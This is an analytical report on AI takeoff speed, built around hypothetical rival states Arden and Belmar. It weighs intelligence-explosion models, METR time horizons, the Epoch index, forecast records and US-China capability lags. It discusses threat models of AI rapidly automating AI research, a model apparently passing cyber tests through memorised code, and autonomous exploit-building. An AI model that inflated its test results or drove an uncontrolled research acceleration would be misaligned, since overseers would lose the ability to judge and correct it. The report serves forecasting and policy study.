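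A vertical asymptote still appears on a logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But Ord warns that some measures can become infinite while others reach a ceiling. Suppose the chance that an AI fails during an hour of work falls from 4 per cent to 3, 2 and 1 per cent in successive years. Its average time between failures rises from 25 hours to 33, 50 and 100, and becomes infinite if the failure rate then reaches zero, even though its reliability improved by only one percentage point each year. Time horizons are a similar measure, so they could shoot up without AI overtaking people at work that the tasks do not test.

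For takeoff, the most important distinction is between capability and efficiency. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow. In this model, a software-driven intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

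Tadepalli estimates separate returns to research for capability and for efficiency, and in both cases the threshold for an explosion is 1. The return is 3.45 for capability, which he infers from time horizons (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Somebody who followed only time horizons would therefore think an explosion very likely, even though the efficiency estimate is borderline. Both intervals also include values below the threshold. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he does not regard this as the probability of an explosion.

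The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two is firmer, since it holds in 80 per cent of the simulations. Efficiency progress is also harder to estimate. Published figures range from about 9 per cent a year, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, to 3.2-fold a year. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do. Tadepalli calculates that learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

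These results come from a simplified model of research that leaves out the computing power experiments need and in which AI never automates every task. Even so, they suggest that Belmar should pay at least as much attention to the cost of running AI as to test scores. Tadepalli's preferred estimate of efficiency comes from the falling price of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Belmar can see those prices, but they may reveal little about how efficiently Arden runs its internal models.

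### Whether the world would get a warning

An older dispute is about whether AI would visibly change the world before it became overwhelmingly powerful. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it would. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that this version would already transform the economy and provide large military advantages.

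Christiano also proposed a test, which the research group AI Impacts quotes. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today.

The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still fail this test. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, its growth hardly affects the total until it is about to become the largest part. A reply to the essay calculates when this would happen, assuming that AI output simply adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI matches human output. In the four years before that, AI output has grown from almost nothing, so with some ordinary growth the economy has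 already doubled, and takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But if AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do, and there is no four-year doubling beforehand. The result of the test therefore depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year.

The test has a more basic weakness as a warning, because it can confirm a slow takeoff only after four years of rapid growth, and a fast one only after output has doubled in a single year. Even if world growth jumped to 19 per cent in January 2027, the four-year doubling would not be complete until the end of 2030. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, more than two years earlier. A developer could also use AI to speed up its own research long before the rest of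 the economy adopted it, and Arden might gain a military advantage in the meantime. Christiano may be right that weaker systems will come first, but their effects may not show up in world output in time.

Davidson's later framework, published by Open Philanthropy, avoids the delay in adoption by measuring what AI can do, whether or not businesses use it. It measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. However, someone has to decide when AI has reached 20 per cent, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether takeoff has begun.

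Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought such disagreement would last almost to the end. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) described a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Nobody reported the smoke in five of eight groups of three, but about 75 per cent of students who were alone reported it. He attributed the difference to people's fear of looking foolish in a group. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no sign of advanced AI to have the same effect, because any such sign was "always going to be arguable".

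Yudkowsky's historical examples show that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. But in both cases the technology came sooner than predicted, and Yudkowsky accepts that other people said "fifty years" and were right. He also thinks that Fermi knew what was coming by the last three months, because by then Fermi had all the project's information. The examples therefore support Yudkowsky's view of what outsiders can foresee more strongly than his view of what insiders can.

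They also concern when a technology arrives, not how fast it improves afterwards. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data left uncertainty about the speed of improvement, which suggests that even access to the leading project may not be enough to predict it. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be right if AI visibly transforms the world and people still disagree about how fast it will progress from there.

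Governments could try to create an alarm by agreeing on a threshold in advance. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because they have practised since childhood. The alarm doesn't have to be strong evidence of a fire, and Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm when there was a real fire. This works because leaving a building is only a small inconvenience. A threshold with a false-alarm rate near 38 per cent could sensibly trigger inspections or urgent repairs to vulnerable software. If the agreed response were an attack on Arden's data centres, a false alarm could start a war over an acceleration that had not happened.

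## Public test scores and the record of forecasts

Any such threshold would need a measure that all sides can follow. Analysts rely mostly on two public measures, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both show AI improving faster since 2024 than before. But they mostly cover released models, so Belmar learns from them roughly how capable the AI Arden had some months ago was.

### How METR measures a time horizon

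According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on its tasks, paying them to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed at each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

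A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

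A model's horizon is much shorter when the required reliability is higher than 50 per cent. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours at 50 per cent reliability but only one hour at 80 per cent. If the curve through those two points held at higher reliability, the model's horizon would be about 13 minutes at 90 per cent and eight seconds at 99 per cent. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the eight-second figure is only an illustration. The drop helps to explain why the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50 per cent a low bar. In AI research, his objection matters less when a computer can easily check the result, because the agent can try again, and more when an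 unnoticed mistake would waste weeks of computing time.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources. Witkin adds that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in two hours.

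Records from inside a developer suggest that AI agents can handle much longer tasks on benchmarks than in the company's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Fitting a curve like METR's to those figures gives a 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. On METR's own tasks, the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark horizons are 33 to 41 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and Google.

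The difference in pace is smaller. On the same rough curve, OpenAI's 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, compared with a little under four on METR's tasks. At 80 per cent reliability, however, it rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. That fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon has grown much more slowly than one would expect from METR's chart. These estimates come from two points a month and could easily be wrong by a good deal.

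Errors in the human times affect the length of the horizons more than the trend. If METR overestimated every human time by 50 per cent, every horizon would be 50 per cent too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with several allowances for such errors. Each allowance changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

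### Joining benchmarks into one index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the leading models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining 37 of them, with a method that resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model one number for ability, θ (theta), and each benchmark one number for difficulty, b, and another, a, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematics benchmarks:

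expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models were tested on both.

Epoch AI's scores use arbitrary units, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. That is a rise of about 1.5 points a month. Epoch gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval covers nearly five months of progress at that rate, so one new model's score is weak evidence that the pace has changed.

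### Changes of pace since 2024

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), a METR report of 20 November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 each year at the first rate and by a factor of ten at the second.

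Part of the change comes from the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new suite, METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of about 4.3 months, a fifth shorter than its estimate for the same period with the old suite.

The two measures also differ on when the pace changed and by how much. Epoch's index shows a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024, the break that Ho and colleagues found with the same method. METR's time horizons show a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024.

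Epoch tested eight curves on four measures of AI progress to find out what kind of acceleration this was. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which has a vertical asymptote. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This is a fairer comparison than choosing the curve that best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly.

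Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and the mathematics index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these best, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure was WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best, though Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

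A pair of straight lines would mean that developers found a better method once and progress has been fast but steady since. A curve that keeps bending upwards would look more like a takeoff. Epoch found that several such curves predicted almost as well as the two lines on any one measure, so the test showed that AI progress had accelerated but not whether it was still accelerating. The three measures that showed acceleration all come from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

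METR's newer results are evidence against the plateau that Ge and colleagues could not rule out. The longest horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, although METR used different tasks for the two measurements.

### When models outgrow the test

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans almost a year of progress at the doubling time METR then used, so Mythos could have been behind the trend or far ahead of it.

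The interval was so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. The longest task in the suite took people about 30 hours, and few came close to that, so the upper end of the interval depended on a handful of results. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. The problem had begun with Opus 4.6, for which Timothy Lee (2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee suggests that some of the apparent acceleration could be an artefact of the test.

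Marcus pointed out that the suite still had long enough tasks to measure the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability. That horizon is easier to measure because it falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has plenty. But it cannot show whether a model could carry out a project that lasts weeks, which is closer to what forecasters of automated research need to know.

Harder tasks are expensive to make. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons double every 3.6 months, leading models would go from a 16-hour horizon to a 32-hour one in that time, and METR would soon have to pay for longer tasks again.

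For the November report, METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. The longer tasks made it possible again to measure that month's models usefully.

METR also added tasks that a computer cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues, however, did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Choosing which experiment to run next is also hard to score, and if AI remains poor at it, people will keep slowing the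 rest of the research however long the coding horizon becomes.

### How long a change takes to recognise

Todd reviewed the evidence in the spring of 2026 and concluded that AI progress might have begun to accelerate, but that it was too early to tell. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than three months after its predecessor, and Mythos came two months later. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates placed it roughly on trend on Epoch's version.

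Comparing the two indexes provided weaker evidence than it seemed to, because both placements of Mythos came from the same data. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the outside estimate had only converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale.

Todd thought the jump had more plausible explanations than a feedback loop, because AI did not yet seem to make researchers productive enough to cause it. Anthropic had been behind on the index and might have been catching up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating.

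Revenue also seemed to show acceleration. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would accelerate as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth sped up. Belmar could misread any national total in the same way, such as spending on AI research.

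Todd proposed waiting three months for more releases, better estimates of researchers' productivity and more data on revenue and computing prices. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that by November METR had investigated inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as before. If that is right, the speedup had begun about half a year before Todd found it too early to tell, and another half year passed before METR published its estimate. Detection was much slower than in Ho and colleagues' simulation, where nobody had to decide whether a large training run or a company catching up had caused the change.

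### How forecasts fared

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July.

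Todd was more optimistic than most but still badly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Todd predicted that the best model would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 per cent by September.

These results are a reason not to expect slow AI progress merely because most experts do. They are weaker evidence about the next 18 months, because the forecasts all covered the same period. Reasoning models and heavy investment raised many results together in that period, so a hundred missed questions may reflect only a few independent mistakes.

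Forecasters can also overcorrect. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member withdrew a forecast for 2026 that Opus 4.6 already seemed to have passed by February. At least some of the time, that model could solve 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. The essay said it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. In November, METR put the longest public time horizon at up to 27 hours, close to the figure the essay had abandoned as too low. The new tasks may have been harder than the old ones, which would make both the forecast and its withdrawal hard to score.

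### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

The best-known forecast of takeoff speed is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers in August. By December it far exceeds people at every intellectual task. Takeoff, as defined here, lasts about four months, from August to December.

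The group later moved its expected dates back, then forward again. Its first published model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saw two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knew how long a horizon AI would need to replace the programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether horizons would begin to grow faster than exponentially.

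Todd reports the argument that an AI that has learnt the planning and error correction needed for a project of several weeks should be able to manage one of several months. A reader of Todd's essay replied that junior programmers who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks still cannot run a project of a million lines of code. The same time horizon today leads to very different dates for automation depending on which view is right.

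Lifland and colleagues therefore switched to measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. Their method extrapolates the rate at which this gain has been doubling, where a gain of 100 per cent means that programmers work twice as fast as they would without AI. The August dates were slightly earlier than before, and the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The forecasters define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up.

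Less than three months later, METR's estimate from Anthropic led to a large revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from it that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they tried several ways of estimating the month.

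| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff say AI gives them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in programmers' speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

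The methods behind these dates share much of their data, and several depend on what Anthropic's own staff report, so the agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed. Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate, including more than 96 per cent of those in Kokotajlo's version, so the date rests on outcomes that were unlikely under the model. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They could not establish why the model had been wrong, so they could not know whether the remaining runs matched the estimate for the right reasons.

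### Where forecasters now disagree

After METR's investigation, the mood also changed well outside the AI Futures Project. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. The magazine adds that most people who worry about such risks expect the extreme ones in a few years rather than a few months.

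The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI progress because a computer can check a proof, and METR's results on judgement suggest that other fields may not follow as fast.

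The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, which falls between the views of Erdil and the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have revised their dates months sooner and some are now overreacting.

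Much of this disagreement is about when AI will match people, but some of the forecasts also imply how fast takeoff would be. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so if both arrive on those dates, they would be at most a year apart. Patel's dates put about two years between AI that matches AI researchers and AI that matches experts in everything. Even Erdil's 20 per cent chance of such an explosion before 2029 would be a large risk for Belmar to ignore, but it is a poor basis for an attack, because it leaves an 80 per cent chance that none occurs before then.

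Belmar cannot find out how fast takeoff will be by trusting the forecaster with the best record. A forecaster who predicted every benchmark score of the past two years would have shown skill at extending trends, and would do equally well in the first six months of the fast and slow paths compared earlier. Predicting takeoff speed requires knowing how the trend will change once AI does the research, and nobody has had the chance to demonstrate that skill.

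The closest thing to a test so far is how much AI has already sped up AI research. Like the AI Futures Project, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had forecast this speed-up. He expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is correct, both forecasts were much too low. But METR's range for the total acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times, with roughly four fifths of it due to AI, and Greenblatt's forecast was right if the true figure is at the bottom of that range.

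## Measuring who is ahead, and by how much

METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns the pace of one developer. Belmar also needs to know how far Arden's developers are ahead of its own. Analysts express such a gap in index points, as a ratio of capability or in months.

Benchmark scores are easy to misread because the scale can change. In October 2026, *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. About a month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 47 for Kimi and 65 for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had released a stronger model, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its benchmarks, which is why Kimi's score fell.

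A ratio of two models' odds of success has a clearer meaning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. It gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 13 times as good. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time, but if DeepSeek V4 already solves it 99 per cent of the time, the same ratio makes almost no practical difference.

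An analyst can state the gap in months by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an Artificial Analysis index that keeps one scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag would have been 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot presented the model. By 3 December it was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

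All three figures are based on past progress, but lead time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Kimi was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, and Moonshot will close that gap in three months only if it improves as fast as the leader did.

According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would reach the closed models' present level in about three months and overtake them in about eleven. But METR later estimated that horizons for the leading public models were doubling every 3.6 months. If closed models kept to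 that rate and open models still doubled every 3.9 months, open models would never catch up.

### Current estimates and why they differ

CAISI compared the best publicly released American and Chinese models and put China about eight months behind in spring 2026. Other analysts measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January and May 2026. Raschka puts the lag in December at about three months for Kimi, the best Chinese open-weight model, and six for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one.

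The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyberattack skills of two Chinese open-weight models and found them four to seven months behind the frontier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
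|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Best Chinese and best American public models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
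| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and closed models | About 6 months |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's published results put V4 level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and found V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten on private ones.

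Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, and the answers can end up in its training data by accident. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in cyber tests by the security company Irregular, memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs examined.

The lag also varies by task, which an average hides. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 per cent on a mathematics contest, against 99 for GPT-5.5, but only 44 against 78 on a private programming benchmark. AISI found a lag of four months on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model never gained full control of the target, while the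 leading American models did so in 20 cases.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, because Alibaba has kept the weights of its Qwen4-Max private. In late November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed that model at 1,752 points for front-end coding on Arena, a site where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead by less than the margin of error, at 1,761, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,683. These votes measure what users prefer, which may have little to do with research or military value.

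Uncertainty in a model's score also makes its lag uncertain. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put it at least eight months behind, while one at the top would put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time. Some of the error probably shifts all models' scores together, which would make the lag less uncertain than this range suggests.

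CAISI's estimate of eight months is the best available for the gap between American and Chinese developers, because it compares the two countries directly and relies partly on private tests. But it describes the spring of 2026, and CAISI is part of the government of one of the competitors. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, whereas The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap has stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index.

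### Unreleased models and copied ones

All these estimates depend on when developers release their models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Arden and Belmar both release models three months after finishing them, the lag between their public releases is still accurate. But if Arden starts waiting six months while Belmar still waits three, Belmar will appear to be catching up, and Arden's true lead will be three months longer than it looks.

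Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders, so a comparison of publicly available models would leave it out. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyber exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Followers delay releases too. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that developers are taking longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, which makes open-weight models look further behind than they are.

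The follower may also be learning from the leader's released models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware reports that much of Chinese developers' recent progress is widely believed to be due to distillation, though several of the developers deny it. It suggests that tighter American defences against distillation could help widen the gap to about nine months. That is a projection, and new limits on renting chips abroad could have the same effect.

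If distillation matters that much, the public lag partly reflects how soon American companies release their models. Arden could then slow Belmar down by keeping its best models for its own research, as it might well do during a takeoff. The lag measured in earlier years would then underestimate Belmar's future lead time.

### How observers misjudged DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store and that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by almost 20 per cent. Anyone who had judged DeepSeek by its previous model, V3, had reason to be surprised, because *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that V3 was almost ten months behind when it came out in December 2024.

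After R1, China seemed to have nearly caught up. Mozilla's data showed almost no gap between open and closed models by February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.3, between OpenAI's o1-preview at 135.2 and o1 at 142.3. The first model to reach R1's score was o1, which came out 34 days before R1. Raschka puts the lag at 130 days, which matches the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Epoch AI's data are compatible with either figure, because the range for R1's score is 135.2 to 141.2 and the low end equals o1-preview's score.

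Both figures were poor predictors of how long Chinese developers would need to match o1. On Epoch AI's index, the first Chinese model to pass o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, six months after R1. An updated R1 had come within about half a point of o1 in May, well inside the margin of error, so Chinese developers matched o1 roughly four to six months after R1.

OpenAI also had a better model, o3, which it announced in December 2024, a month before R1, but did not release until April 2025. The released version scored 146.8. If the December version was about as good, R1 was more than seven points behind OpenAI's best model, rather than three. In Epoch AI's later data, no Chinese model passed o3 until late January 2026, a year after R1, although DeepSeek came within a point in December 2025.

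R1 therefore came unusually close, but Mozilla found that the gap had widened again to 3.3 percentage points by mid-2026. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that many Americans still feel the "DeepSeek shock". They see that China is behind on benchmarks but suspect it has an advantage that the benchmarks miss.

### What a lead of six months is worth

If the leader's time horizon doubles at a steady rate and the follower is on the same path, the ratio between their horizons is

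ratio = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead is 1.67 doublings, so the leader's time horizon is about 3.2 times as long as the follower's. If the horizon doubled every month, the same lead would be six doublings, and the leader's horizon would be 64 times as long. Suppose Arden's AI can complete tasks that take a person 64 hours. Belmar's AI, six months behind, could complete 20-hour tasks in the first case and one-hour tasks in the second.

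| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, March 2025) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 8 | 64 | 256 |

Faster progress also makes errors in estimating the lead time more serious. Current estimates put the best Chinese models about three to eight months behind. At today's pace, that means a ratio between 1.8 and 4.7. If the pace rose to one doubling a month, the ratio would be between 8 and 256, and a government could hardly plan for both ends of that range.

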